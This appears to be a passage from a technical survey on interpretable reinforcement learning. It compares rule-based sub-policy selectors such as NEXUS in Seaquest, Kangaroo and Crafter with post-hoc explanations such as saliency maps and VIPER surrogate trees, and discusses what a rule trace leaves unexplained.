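1. The agent tries a training arena and picks a sub-policy at random each time the previous one stops. The system records the facts that held at each choice and the sub-policy that followed. It then labels the whole episode 1 for success or −1 for failure, and it uses no other reward.
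2. The system groups similar pairs of situation and sub-policy from all the episodes and computes the expected outcome of each group, much like an action value. A purely random selector eventually visited about 120 such pairs.
3. A program called ILASP searches for logical statements that rank the sub-policies in line with these values. This is inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning in which the program looks for rules that account for a set of examples, given some background knowledge.

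The learned statements are called weak constraints. Each one expresses a preference and has a priority level. When several sub-policies are possible, the system compares them at the highest level first and moves to a lower level only if they are tied. Mitchener and colleagues print four lines of the final selector:

| Level | Learned constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | initiate(climb) | If a ramp is available, climb it. |
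| 8 | initiate(collect), not lava | If there is no lava, collect the goals. |
| 5 | initiate(explore(V1)), occludes(V1) | If an object hides the goal, explore that object. |
| 1 | initiate(rotate) | If nothing is visible, rotate until something is. |

An observer can read this from the top down, much like the Seaquest program. A researcher put surfacing at the top in Seaquest, but climbing is at the top here because of how the training episodes turned out.

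However, priority levels don't guarantee a single answer. In the third line, V1 stands for any object. If two objects could be hiding the goal, the line ranks exploring each one equally, so it explains why the agent explores but not why it goes to one object instead of the other.

The system learned its selector from seven training arenas, and the researchers tested it on 900 arenas it hadn't seen. Its score would have placed third in the 2019 Animal-AI competition, which had 60 submissions. It beat the best submission in seven test categories and the average of the top ten in four more. The system was also easy to extend. After the researchers added the sub-policy for avoiding red objects and one arena with such an object, the selector learned when to use that sub-policy.

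The figure of seven arenas understates how much training the system used. It excludes the separate arenas in which the researchers trained the sub-policies, and the agent made many random attempts in each of the seven. With only a few successful attempts to learn from, the selector was already competent at many tasks, but its results were unstable on counting and on working out where food must be by elimination. The method also depends on some random attempts succeeding. On a task that requires a long series of correct choices, few would succeed, so the system would have little to learn from.

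### Rules trained as a neural network

*Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) learns rules by gradually adjusting weights, the way an ordinary neural network is trained. Its rules choose single actions, but a selector could use the same design with sub-policies as its outputs.

DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, a way of writing a condition as several alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative is a list of facts joined by "and". The network has one layer of units that act like "and" and another that act like "or". Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and each unit computes

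y = tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + β), where β = δ (max |wᵢ| − Σ |wᵢ|)

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so a clearly positive total gives a value close to 1 (true) and a clearly negative total gives one close to −1 (false). The unit acts as an "and" when δ is 1 and as an "or" when δ is −1.

For example, suppose a unit has two inputs with weights of 6. For an "and" unit, β = 6 − 12 = −6. If both inputs are true, the total is 12 − 6 = 6, which is true. If only one is true, the inputs cancel and the total is −6, which is false. For an "or" unit, β is +6, so one true input gives a total of 6, which is true. A negative weight works as "not". Training starts with δ close to zero and increases its strength gradually, because the network may not learn any rules if the logic is strict from the start.

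The "MT" in the name refers to the mechanism for choosing one action. The network passes its outputs through a softmax, a standard function that converts numbers into probabilities adding up to 1. But a rule trace requires the actions to be mutually exclusive, meaning that exactly one output is true. A softmax alone doesn't ensure this, since it can produce probabilities such as 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

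Baugh and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training for any mismatch between an output's truth value and its action's probability. If the best policy always takes the same action in a given state, that action's probability approaches 1 and the others approach 0, and the penalty pushes the truth values to match. This encourages mutual exclusivity but can't guarantee it.

To get readable rules, the researchers remove connections that make no difference, round the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6, and translate each unit into a logical statement. In a small corridor where the controls are reversed at one position, this produced two rules. The agent goes left if it is at position 1 and right if it isn't. The rules never overlap, they cover every position, and a person can read them in either order.

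In a harder task, where the agent has to open three doors, six of 32 training runs never learned to finish the corridor. Of the 26 that did, 25 produced a working set of rules. The other failed because rounding the weights made two actions true at once.

This happened because rounding removed the differences in importance between conditions. One action depended on three conditions joined by "or", with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. In the problem state, only the condition with the smallest weight was true, and the other two outweighed it, so the network did not select the action. After rounding, all three conditions had a weight of 6, so one true condition was enough for the rules to select this action as well as the correct one. A solver could find such a clash in the finished rules, but someone would still have to decide which action should take priority.

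The rules can also be mutually exclusive without being easy to understand. In the door task, the network received a grid of cells and learned its own predicates from it, such as a₅ and a₈. To understand a rule like "turn right if a₅ and a₈", someone has to work out which features of the grid make those predicates true. Baugh and colleagues automatically search for the smallest definitions of the predicates in terms of these features. For a game like Seaquest, a designer could avoid the problem by supplying predicates with meaningful names as inputs.

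With this method, a person can edit the rules and convert them back into a network. When the researchers changed how the agent had to finish the corridor, an ordinary network trained on the original version failed. The rule-based agent finished in the fewest possible steps after a few edits to its rules and no retraining. As with NEXUS, though, the edited rules come partly from what the agent learned and partly from what a person decided.

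Sometimes it is easier to train an ordinary network first and then derive the rules from it, a process called distillation. Baugh and colleagues did this for a task in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger, because they couldn't get their own network to learn it directly. After the rounding step, the distilled copies failed to complete the task within 200 moves from an average of 3.3 of the 300 starting positions. In *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues also distil a trained policy into rules, using an established rule-mining algorithm called CN2.

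*MAGNets* (Dey, Gangopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) splits a large trained network into several small ones and combines their outputs with a set of linear equations. It calls this set a Rule List, although the equations have no conditions. Each equation calculates the score of one action as a weighted sum of the small networks' outputs, with fixed weights. Every equation applies in every state, and choosing among discrete actions requires comparing the scores. As with the action values of a neural selector, an observer can't trace the choice to a single rule.

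MAGNets does make policies smaller and easier for software to verify. Over 16 control tasks, its policies had on average about a ninth as many parameters as the originals, and on most tasks they performed nearly as well. For a task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, Dey and colleagues divided the possible positions and speeds into 252 boxes and calculated which actions the policy could take in each. Most boxes had one possible action, and the few that had several could be divided further. This shows at which positions and speeds the policy takes each action, but not which fact about the car led to it.

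### Rules derived from a model of the task

If a designer can describe what each action requires and what it changes, an algorithm can work out when the agent should take that action. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with BISON, a system for simulated robots. Readable rules choose a high-level action such as "pick up the block", and a neural network carries it out. BISON needs a description of the actions, a function that turns the robot's observations into facts, and some successful demonstrations.

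It derives the rules by goal regression, which means starting from the goal and working backwards through a demonstration. At each action, it calculates what must have been true beforehand:

condition before = (condition after − facts the action adds) ∪ facts the action requires

Suppose the goal is to have a block on a shelf. The last action was placing it there, which requires the robot to be at the shelf and holding the block. This gives the first rule. The action before that was moving to the shelf. Moving supplies the fact that the robot is at the shelf, so the remaining condition is that it is holding the block somewhere else. Continuing backwards through the demonstration, and replacing the particular block and shelf with variables, gives four rules for any object x that should be at location l but isn't there yet:

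1. If the robot is holding x and is at l, place x.
2. If the robot is holding x and is somewhere else, move to l.
3. If the robot's gripper is free and it is where x is, pick up x.
4. If the gripper is free and the robot is somewhere else, move to x.

The rules are ordered by how close they are to the goal, and the robot uses the first one that applies, as in a teleo-reactive program. Unlike the NEXUS rules and the learned constraints, each rule is justified by the description of the actions, which implies that the step leads towards the goal. This justification depends on how accurate the description is. If the designer forgot to mention that picking up one block can knock over another, the rules would have the same error.

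BISON's rules are not mutually exclusive. If two blocks are out of place, the fourth rule applies to both, and the robot chooses between them arbitrarily. The trace would show why the robot is moving towards a block but not why it chose that one. A designer who needed a complete explanation could add a tie-breaking condition, such as going to the nearest block first.

Chen and colleagues trained BISON on demonstrations with three objects and tested it with one to ten. It succeeded in an average of 79% of trials across eight environments. They attribute many of the failures to the neural network that carries out the actions rather than to the rules. Deriving the rules took milliseconds. Without physical execution, the rules solved problems with 10,000 objects in under a minute.

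A planner can also replace selection rules altogether. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner to order sub-policies. The agent explores, notices when a fact about its situation changes, and trains a sub-policy to bring about that change. The planner then looks for a sequence of sub-policies with a high total reward. For example, the agent may fetch coffee because the plan requires it to have coffee before it goes to the office. Explaining that choice takes the whole plan, whereas a NEXUS trace needs only the current state.

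The language model in this system names the sub-policies that the agent discovers, among other jobs, but it does not write the rules for choosing between them. For example, if the agent had coffee before a sub-policy ran and had delivered it afterwards, the model labels that sub-policy "act(coffee, office)". A readable name helps an observer and lets the agent recognise a skill it can reuse in a later task.

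The model also converts instructions into forbidden conditions. For example, it extracts the two objects from "be careful not to bump into any plants and printer", and the system then penalizes the agent and ends the episode whenever the agent touches either. The agent has to learn from these penalties, so it breaks the rule many times before it starts to obey. In a test on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with the instruction not to touch a stone, the violations stopped only after about 1.5 million training samples.

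## What does the traced rule leave unexplained?

When the oxygen reading is 8 and the surfacing rule holds, the trace fully explains why the agent selected surfacing over fighting or rescuing. It doesn't show whether the reading was correct, what training encouraged the surfacing sub-policy to do, or why the submarine then moved left instead of straight up.

Emunds and colleagues claim only partial transparency for NEXUS, which they describe in three decreasing levels. An observer can trace the choice of sub-policy to a single rule and can read the reward function that defines the sub-policy's objective, but can't read how the sub-policy's network picks an action. Even the rule explains the choice of sub-policy only to the extent that its predicates are true, and the researchers assumed they were in most of their experiments.

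### The predicates depend on object detection

The trace entry "enemy within 40 pixels: true" describes the agent's table of objects, which may not match the game. The table always matched in the main experiments, which used no detector, but an agent that works from the screen needs a detector to fill in the table. If the detector places a distant shark 30 pixels away, the close-enemy rule holds, the submarine fights, and the trace contains a false reason that looks the same as a true one.

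Emunds and colleagues expect detectors to be good enough for Atari games, where some methods find objects almost perfectly. For real-world images, they cite SAM 2, a general model for outlining objects, which scores up to 90% on a standard accuracy measure. They also tested their agents with a simulated bad detector that missed 10% of detections and added random errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels to every attribute. When the detector missed an object, the agent kept the values from the previous time step.

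| | Noise at evaluation only | Noise in training and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | All agents did much worse, but the rule-based and hybrid versions still rescued a fairly high number of divers | All NEXUS versions did slightly worse |
| Kangaroo | All agents did better | Small losses and some gains |

The Seaquest results are unsurprising, since an agent trained with unreliable positions should cope with them better than one that has only seen exact ones. The Kangaroo results are odd. Emunds and colleagues suggest that noise during training made the agents explore more and rely less on accidental patterns, but that can't explain why agents trained *without* noise also improved when the researchers added it at evaluation. One guess is that the random errors freed them from places where they would otherwise have got stuck.

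These results measure how well the agents played, not how often a trace would be wrong. A rough calculation suggests that mistakes are common near a threshold. The measured distance between the submarine and an enemy includes two position errors, so its standard deviation is 3 × √2, or about 4.2 pixels. If a shark at the same depth is really 43 pixels away, the measured distance will be below 40 about a quarter of the time, and the trace will wrongly record the enemy as close. If the shark is 30 pixels away, the opposite mistake happens only about 1% of the time.

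The test was also fairly easy. A position from one step ago is usually almost right, and if misses are independent, the detector will miss the same object twice in a row only 1% of the time. A real detector might lose a shark for a whole second while it overlaps another object, or report a shark that doesn't exist. An observer can catch such errors only if the log includes the measured distance and an image of the screen as well as the predicate values. Even with perfect detection, a predicate can be wrong because of a mistake in its code, as when GPT-4o's draft miscounted the divers.

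### The objective of each sub-policy

In NEXUS, each sub-policy *n* has its own reward, rₙ, and its own network, which estimates action values Qₙ(s, a) for that reward alone. The surfacing network, for example, estimates future surfacing rewards and ignores the rewards for fighting and rescuing.

All the networks learn from the same play. The researchers ran 1,024 copies of the game at once, each controlled by one sub-policy at a time. After every step, the program calculated a reward for every sub-policy, including the inactive ones. If a submarine refilled its oxygen while the fighting sub-policy was in control, the surfacing network could learn from that. This is called off-policy learning, because a policy learns from actions that a different policy chose.

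After every 32 steps, the program works backwards through the recorded play and calculates a target for each network, called the λ-return:

Rₙ(t) = rₙ(t) + γ [ λ Rₙ(t+1) + (1 − λ) max Qₙ(s(t+1), a′) ]

The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of what came next. The formula blends two estimates of that value. Rₙ(t+1) is based mainly on the rewards that followed in the recording, while the "max" term is the network's estimate for the best action in the next state. With λ = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary Q-learning, and larger values of λ give more weight to the recording. NEXUS uses λ = 0.65 for the sub-policies when the selector is rule-based.

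For example, suppose the submarine receives no surfacing reward at this step, the λ-return for the next step is 0.1, and the network's estimate for the next state is 0.04. The target is 0 + 0.99 × (0.65 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.04), or about 0.078. Training then moves the surfacing network's value for the chosen action towards 0.078.

Sharing experience in this way slightly distorts the targets. While the submarine is fighting, the recorded rewards reflect how soon a *fighting* submarine refills its oxygen, which may be much later than a surfacing one would. The formula doesn't correct for this, but the effect fades quickly because a recorded reward five steps later has a weight of only (0.99 × 0.65)⁵, or about 11%.

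### Do the sub-policies learn different things?

Emunds and colleagues checked whether training worked by measuring how much of each sub-policy's reward the agents earned. In Seaquest, standard agents without sub-policy rewards mostly shot enemies, while the NEXUS agents learned the three behaviours more evenly. In Kangaroo, the standard agents mostly dealt with threats, while the NEXUS agents reliably climbed and collected fruit. In Crafter, the NEXUS agents learned all five skills, while the standard agent learned only some.

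This shows that the agent as a whole does what its designers wanted. It is weaker evidence about any single sub-policy, because the sub-policies take turns during a game. For instance, the surfacing sub-policy might collect many of the divers on its way up. A more direct test would let one sub-policy control an entire game and measure all three rewards.

Another of their experiments gives some indirect evidence that the sub-policies are not interchangeable when the rules permit several. In the hybrid agent, they replaced the network's choice among the permitted sub-policies with a random one and kept each random choice for at least 20 steps. Performance fell in both games, especially in Seaquest, although keeping each choice for that long may account for part of the loss.

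Giving each sub-policy its own network also seems to matter. Emunds and colleagues trained three agents that each had a single network but used the same sub-policy rewards:

- One received the reward of whichever sub-policy the rule-based selector would have chosen at that step.
- One received all three rewards with equal weights.
- One received all three with fixed weights that a language model had proposed.

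They learned isolated behaviours, such as rescuing divers or surfacing in Seaquest, but didn't coordinate them, and all three performed far worse than NEXUS in both games.

The failure of the agent with the switching reward is the most informative, because that agent had the same rules and rewards as the rule-based NEXUS agent and differed mainly in using a single network to learn everything. It may have failed because its future rewards depended on which rule would hold next, so training could favour steering the game towards whichever rule gave the most reward. In NEXUS, each sub-policy's reward counts at every step regardless of which rule holds, so a sub-policy gains nothing by influencing the selector.

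Separate rewards don't encourage a sub-policy to leave the submarine in a good position for the next one. For example, the rescuing sub-policy might dive to the sea floor for a diver just before the oxygen runs low. The trace would then show a correct decision to surface, even though the trouble began with the rescuing sub-policy.

*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by counting later sub-policies' rewards towards earlier ones. Its system plays Crafter-like games by running sub-policies in a planned order. The sub-policy for collecting iron learns not to rush to the ore if that would leave the agent badly hurt beside an enemy, even though it would have the iron. The sequence works better as a result, but each sub-policy's objective is harder to read because its own reward function no longer contains the whole objective.

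### Names that mislead

Someone who sees "surface" in a log will naturally assume that the sub-policy does what its name suggests. But training follows the reward, and Emunds and colleagues changed all of the rewards that GPT-4o drafted for Seaquest:

| Sub-policy | GPT-4o's draft | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | −1 for a collision | none, because the researchers dropped this sub-policy |
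| Fight | +0.5 when the number of enemies falls | +1 when the score rises, −1 for losing a life |
| Rescue | based on how near the divers are | based on the number of divers collected |
| Surface | +2 for surfacing with six divers, +0.5 for surfacing with low oxygen | +0.1 for refilling oxygen |

"Fight" is the most misleading name, and "score points and stay alive" would be more accurate. When the researchers dropped the sub-policy for avoiding obstacles, they moved the penalty for dying into the fighting reward. If the log shows "fight" while the submarine flees from a shark, the agent may therefore be working as intended. The fighting reward also counts any increase in score, which in Seaquest includes the points for delivering a full load of divers.

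The name "surface" describes the sub-policy's behaviour but not its purpose. The surfacing rule also holds when all six divers are aboard, and the reason shown in the trace is then to deliver them, but the sub-policy is rewarded only for refilling oxygen. This usually makes no difference, because the submarine does both at the surface. But if the tank is nearly full, there is little reward for surfacing. The submarine might then stay underwater with six divers aboard, and an observer could easily mistake this for a fault in the rule.

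A readable reward can also have loopholes. If a replacement submarine starts with a full tank, and the code counts any rise in oxygen as a refill, the surfacing sub-policy earns a reward for losing the submarine. A designer could check for this by computing the reward for a recorded death.

Two names can also refer to the same behaviour. *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options* (Ye, Chau and colleagues, 2026) describes H²RL, a system whose Seaquest rules select among sub-policies that include "get air" and "deliver diver". Both have the same training conditions and the same reward, +1.5 for being at the surface. The two names describe different reasons for selecting that behaviour.

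The rule for "get air" requires low oxygen, at least one diver aboard, and no enemy above the submarine. The diver requirement probably reflects the game's penalty for surfacing without one. Still, a person who knew only the rule's name would not expect it to stay inactive while a submarine with no divers aboard ran out of air.

### The action itself

The trace identifies the sub-policy and its objective, but a neural network makes the rest of the decision. If the submarine moves left while surfacing, it does so because the surfacing network gave "left" the highest value. Those values are no easier to interpret than the values a neural selector gives to sub-policies. NEXUS therefore divides the unreadable part of the agent into several networks and makes only the choice between them readable.

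Dividing the agent into sub-policies still narrows the possible reasons for an action. With a single network, a move to the left could serve any of the agent's goals. Here the observer knows that the move came from a network trained to refill the oxygen tank, and can look for a reason why going left might help with that, such as a shark overhead.

How much remains unexplained depends on the game. Emunds and colleagues also tested NEXUS on Freeway, in which the player crosses a busy road. The sub-policies there, "move up" and "avoid crash", mostly mean going forward and standing still, so the sub-policy almost determines the action. In Seaquest, a submarine that is fighting has to line up with an enemy, face it, fire and dodge, and the trace records all of this as one word. NUDGE, whose rules choose single actions, does explain each shot, but only because someone wrote rules for aiming and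 firing.

In H²RL, Ye and colleagues give up the trace altogether. They use rules to guide the early part of training, in two stages:

1. Rules choose among sub-policies that the researchers trained beforehand, while a separate neural policy learns alongside. A gate mixes the two, so the probability of each action is β × (its probability under the rules' choice) + (1 − β) × (its probability under the neural policy), where β is between 0 and 1.
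2. The researchers discard the rules, the sub-policies and the gate, and continue training the neural policy by itself.

During the first stage, a trace would only partly explain an action, because the neural policy also affects it. After the second, there are no rules left to trace. The rules can still have a lasting effect on how an agent plays. In Kangaroo, three standard agents never reached the second floor, because they stayed in a corner and punched enemies for points. When Ye and colleagues trained two of these kinds of agent on recordings of the rule-driven agent, both reached the fourth floor in every run, although the rule-driven agent itself reached it in only 30% of runs. The rules are part of such an agent's history, but an observer could not cite them as the reason for anything it does now.

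### Finding the cause of a bad outcome

If a game goes wrong, an observer can check the predicates, the rule, the objective and the execution, in that order. Each check is useful only if the earlier ones have found no fault. For example, a choice based on a false oxygen reading is not evidence that the rule is wrong.

| Possible fault | How to check | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predicate | Compare the logged values with the screen | Fix the detector or the predicate's code |
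| Wrong rule | Replay the situation with another sub-policy, or switch earlier | Change a condition, a threshold or the order |
| Wrong objective | Compare the sub-policy's rewards for the bad outcome and a better one | Change the reward and retrain |
| Poor execution | See whether a person can do better from the same state | Train for longer or on more varied situations |

In the Seaquest state traced earlier, the submarine surfaces with oxygen at 8 and an enemy 30 pixels away. Suppose the enemy is a shark and the submarine hits it on the way up.

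The observer first looks at the screen. If the oxygen gauge showed 18 instead of 8, the predicate was wrong, and the submarine shouldn't have been surfacing. If the gauge showed 8 and the shark was about 30 pixels away, the predicates were right.

To check the rule, the observer restores the game to the moment of the decision and selects fighting instead. If the submarine destroys the shark and still reaches the surface in time, the surfacing rule shouldn't take priority in this state. If it runs out of air, fighting was no better, but the agent may have started surfacing too late. To test this, the observer can go back further and select surfacing when the air level is 15 or 20. If the submarine then gets past the shark safely, and nobody could have done so from a level of 8, the threshold is too low.

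If there was instead enough air at 8 to steer around the shark, the rule was reasonable and the problem lies in the sub-policy. Its final reward gives +0.1 for refilling oxygen but no penalty for losing the submarine. A collision reduces the sub-policy's total reward only by preventing later refills, so training gives it little incentive to take a longer, safer route. To test whether the reward is at fault, the observer could add the penalty that the fighting reward already has, retrain the sub-policy, and check whether collisions become rare.

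If the collisions continue and a person can easily avoid the shark from the same saved state, the likely cause is poor execution. The network's training may have included too few sharks in that position, or its estimates may be inaccurate. There is no rule to read here, so the observer has to experiment, for example by moving the shark and checking whether the submarine turns.

The original trace would look the same in all of these cases. The observer can use it to decide where to start, but finding the fault requires a screen recording and a simulator that can save and restore the game. Restoring an earlier state is difficult outside a simulator, as Zabounidis and colleagues note about their own use of saved states. With a real robot, the observer might have only the log and the video.

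### Correcting specifications from experience

SCALAR automates part of this diagnosis. A language model, GPT-5, specifies each sub-policy's preconditions and effects. When the sub-policy first succeeds, GPT-5 compares the specification with ten successful attempts and corrects any mismatch. After a correction, the system discards the partly trained sub-policy and restarts its training.

Most of the corrections concern quantities. GPT-5 estimated that the agent would need 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron to mine a diamond, apparently because it relied on Minecraft's recipes. The agent needed only 9, 5 and 1. Zabounidis and colleagues found that this correction raised the success rate for collecting a diamond from 67% to 88%. For eating a plant, the rate rose from 0% to 91%. A plant takes about 600 steps to ripen, and the instructions leave out that the agent has to eat, drink and sleep in the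 meantime to survive.

The system examines the whole attempt because the start and end alone can be misleading. Suppose a pickaxe needs three iron, but the plan supplies only two. In a few lucky attempts, the agent finds a third piece nearby and succeeds. Two would seem to be enough from the start and end alone, but the full record shows the agent picking up the third.

Zabounidis and colleagues also changed some recipes to see whether the system would adapt. When a crafting table required three wood instead of two, one number in the old readable specification was wrong, and success at collecting a diamond fell from 88% to 0.7%. It returned to 87% once the system had corrected the specification.

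If NEXUS used this method, as Emunds and colleagues propose, comparing successful and failed ascents in Seaquest might show that 10 is too little oxygen when the submarine is deep. But the method can only express corrections in a fixed vocabulary, so without a predicate for depth, it could only raise the oxygen threshold for every state, not make it depend on depth. Zabounidis and colleagues haven't tested the method in games where the language model is wrong about the basics of the task rather than about specific numbers.

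Looking mainly at successes can also hide useful skills. SCALAR's agent reached the dungeon in Craftax, a larger version of the game, in 58% of attempts, while the best standard agent reached it in 97%. The standard agents had learned to fight because they received rewards for it. An agent can sometimes reach the dungeon without fighting, so the successful attempts never showed that combat was necessary, and SCALAR didn't train its agent to fight.

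### Changing a rule without retraining

A designer can fix a faulty rule by editing a line of code. In the rule-based version of NEXUS, the selector has no trained parts, so the change takes effect immediately and the trace shows the new rule correctly. Whether the agent then plays well depends on the sub-policies, which learned under the old rules.

If a designer lowers the oxygen threshold from 10 to 5 so that the submarine can fight longer, the fighting network will have to act in unfamiliar situations. Under the old rule, the submarine always surfaced when its oxygen was between 5 and 10, so at those levels it was usually on its way up or already near the surface. The edited rule would have it fight in deep water with an oxygen reading of 7, which the fighting network has hardly ever encountered. Shared experience helps little, because no sub-policy produced much experience of this kind.

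Raising the threshold to 20 is probably safer. During training, the submarine was often in deep water with an oxygen reading of 15, and the surfacing network learned from those visits. But the fighting and rescuing sub-policies chose the actions there, so the recordings contain few attempts to surface. Random exploration adds few more, because the share of random actions falls from 100% to 0.1%, apparently within the first tenth of training. The surfacing network would have to rely on what it learned at similar depths with less oxygen. Emunds and colleagues describe the rules as easy to modify, but when they tested trained agents, they changed the games and kept the rules the same.

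The edited rules in Neural DNF-MT worked without retraining, but they selected actions directly, so no neural sub-policy had to work under the changed rules.

Sub-policies can face unfamiliar states even if nobody edits the rules. Ye and colleagues trained theirs in modified versions of the games, with no underwater enemies for the surfacing sub-policies and unlimited oxygen for the shooting sub-policy. In the real game, the rules can send the submarine up through a group of sharks, which its surfacing sub-policy never encountered in training. The trace would correctly show low oxygen and the rule that held, but not that the situation was new to the sub-policy.

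A designer can reduce this risk by continuing to train the sub-policies under the edited rules. NEXUS needs no other changes for this, because the edited rules only change the experience the networks learn from. A precaution that takes less computation is to log how often training included states like the current one, so that an observer can see when a rule has selected a sub-policy for a state unlike those in its training.

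## How does a rule trace differ from an explanation made after the fact?

When a submarine surfaces with oxygen at 8, a rule trace and a list of rules fitted to a neural selector may both show "oxygen below 10" as the reason. But only the rule-based agent surfaced because it tested that condition.

Fidelity measures part of this difference. It is the share of decisions on which an explaining model agrees with the model it explains. A rule trace has 100% fidelity for the choice of sub-policy, because no second model could disagree. The trace can be wrong only if the logging is careless. For example, if the logging code reads the oxygen level one step later than the selector does, the log may show 9 for a choice the selector made at 10. The selector and the log should therefore share one set of predicate values.

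The fitted list is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network. If its fidelity is 95%, it matches the network's choice on 950 of 1,000 decisions and differs on the other 50. In those 50 cases, it may give a reason for surfacing when the submarine actually fought. An observer who has the network's choices can spot these mismatches but has no explanation for them, while one who uses the list to predict the agent's next action gets no warning of a mismatch.

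Average fidelity also doesn't show which choices the surrogate gets wrong. The hybrid Seaquest agent surfaced in 7% of time steps, or about 70 in every 1,000. A surrogate that matched the other 930 choices but missed 50 of those 70 would still have a fidelity of 95%. If it never surfaced, the submarine would run out of air, but its fidelity would still be 93%.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map showing which parts of the input most influence a network's output. One way to make one is to blur a small patch of the screen, measure how much the output changes, and repeat for every patch. Another is to paint over a whole object with the background colour and measure how much the action values change.

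In Seaquest, a saliency map might highlight the oxygen gauge and a nearby shark. This would suggest that both affect the output, but not that the shark stops mattering once oxygen falls below 10. In an example from *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), the map of evidence that a picture shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map of evidence that it shows a flute.

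People tend to fill in what an explanation leaves out. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about trained agents using saliency maps. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

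Atrey and colleagues then tested a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. The claim is that trained agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall, which lets the ball reach the top layers. One trained agent's saliency map did highlight the tunnel strongly. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the map should also highlight a tunnel elsewhere. The researchers mirrored the bricks to move the tunnel to the other side, and in a second test they mirrored the ball and paddle too. The highlighting didn't follow the tunnel in either test.

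This makes the map poor evidence for the strategy, at least for this agent, but it doesn't show what the agent was doing instead. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing them by changing the state of the game. Blurring part of the screen is a weaker test because it can produce an image the game would never display, and the network's output for such an image may mean very little.

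### Surrogate trees and rules

A surrogate at least gives an answer in every state. Decision trees are the most common kind of surrogate in Saulières's survey, which lists 17 works that use them and two that use rules. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, such as "is oxygen below 10?", that ends in a choice. Each path through the tree amounts to a rule, and exactly one path applies to each state, so a tree has the disjointness and coverage that a rule trace needs.

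*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced a widely used method for fitting such trees, called VIPER. It works in rounds:

1. The network plays the game in the first round, and the latest tree plays in each later round. The program records the states that come up.
2. The program labels each state with the action that the network would choose there.
3. It adds these examples to those from earlier rounds and draws a sample in which some states count for more than others.
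4. It fits a new tree to the sample. After the last round, it keeps the tree that performed best.

The tree has to do some of the playing because its mistakes lead to states that the network would never reach. A tree that learned only from the network's games would have no examples of how to recover.

The weighting in the third step deals with the problem of rare but important decisions. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several agents, gives the weight of a state as

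weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the value of the state under the network's policy and the second term is the value of the worst action. If every action is about equally good, the weight is close to zero and a mistake costs little. The same formula works for a selector. In two of the Seaquest states from the 2025 NEXUS poster, the values of the two permitted sub-policies differed by 10.50 and by 4.68, so VIPER would sample the first state a little over twice as often.

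VIPER's trees can still be too large to read. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than those produced by the method it built on, which ignored action values. It also reports that better trade-offs between size and performance exist. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that software can always find the path behind a decision, but a person can't work through a deep tree by hand.

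Coppens and colleagues distilled a network that plays a version of Super Mario into rules. Their agent sees a 10-by-10 grid of squares around Mario and either presses one of five buttons or does nothing. The researchers recorded 50 games and noted every action that was at least 90% as probable as the network's most probable action. They treated these actions as equally good, so the rule-learning program could pick whichever one led to simpler rules.

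The result was an ordered list of ten rules, seven of which select jumping. Jumping was usually the best action, so the list was a fair summary of the network's usual behavior. But Mario also has to move right to finish the level, and the list didn't make him do this often enough. Coppens and colleagues argue that a higher accuracy target would not have solved the problem, because a mistake harmless in one state can ruin the game in another.

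They instead let the network play again, recorded each step where the rules' choice differed from the network's, and learned more detailed rules from those steps. Over 50 games, the refined list scored about as well as the network, but it was harder to read. For example, one rule that had selected jumping based on two conditions gained a seven-condition exception that makes Mario move right.

Tolerating equally good actions also has a drawback. If jumping and moving right are about equally good in some state, the list may give a reason for jumping that played no part in the network's choice. That is fine for someone who wants a simple policy that works, but less so for understanding why the network jumped.

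### The same choice for a different reason

Even a surrogate that agrees with the network every time may give the wrong reason for its choices. Oxygen in Seaquest runs down at a constant rate. Suppose a neural selector receives both the oxygen level and a count of the steps since the submarine last filled its tank. In ordinary play, a high count always comes with low oxygen, so a network that used only the count could surface at the same moments as one that used only the oxygen level. A surrogate could therefore match the recorded choices perfectly by testing either input, even if the network used the other.

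To find out whether the network uses the tank level or the count, a researcher would have to change one without the other, for example by refilling the tank in the simulator without resetting the count. If the submarine surfaces anyway, the network was relying on the count. This experiment is unnecessary with a rule-based selector. The surfacing rule doesn't include the count, so the count can't affect the choice.

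Rudin illustrates the same problem with COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a model to the scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce many of the scores even if COMPAS doesn't use race, which Rudin considers entirely possible. She would rather call such models "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

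LEGIBLE is a 2025 system for testing whether a network has learned the general reason that a rule suggests. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues applied it to standard deep Q-networks in six Pac-Man levels and five driving simulations. LEGIBLE first runs the network for 600 games or drives. LIME, an established method, then estimates which facts matter to individual decisions. It slightly changes the state many times, records the network's choice each time and fits a simple model to the results.

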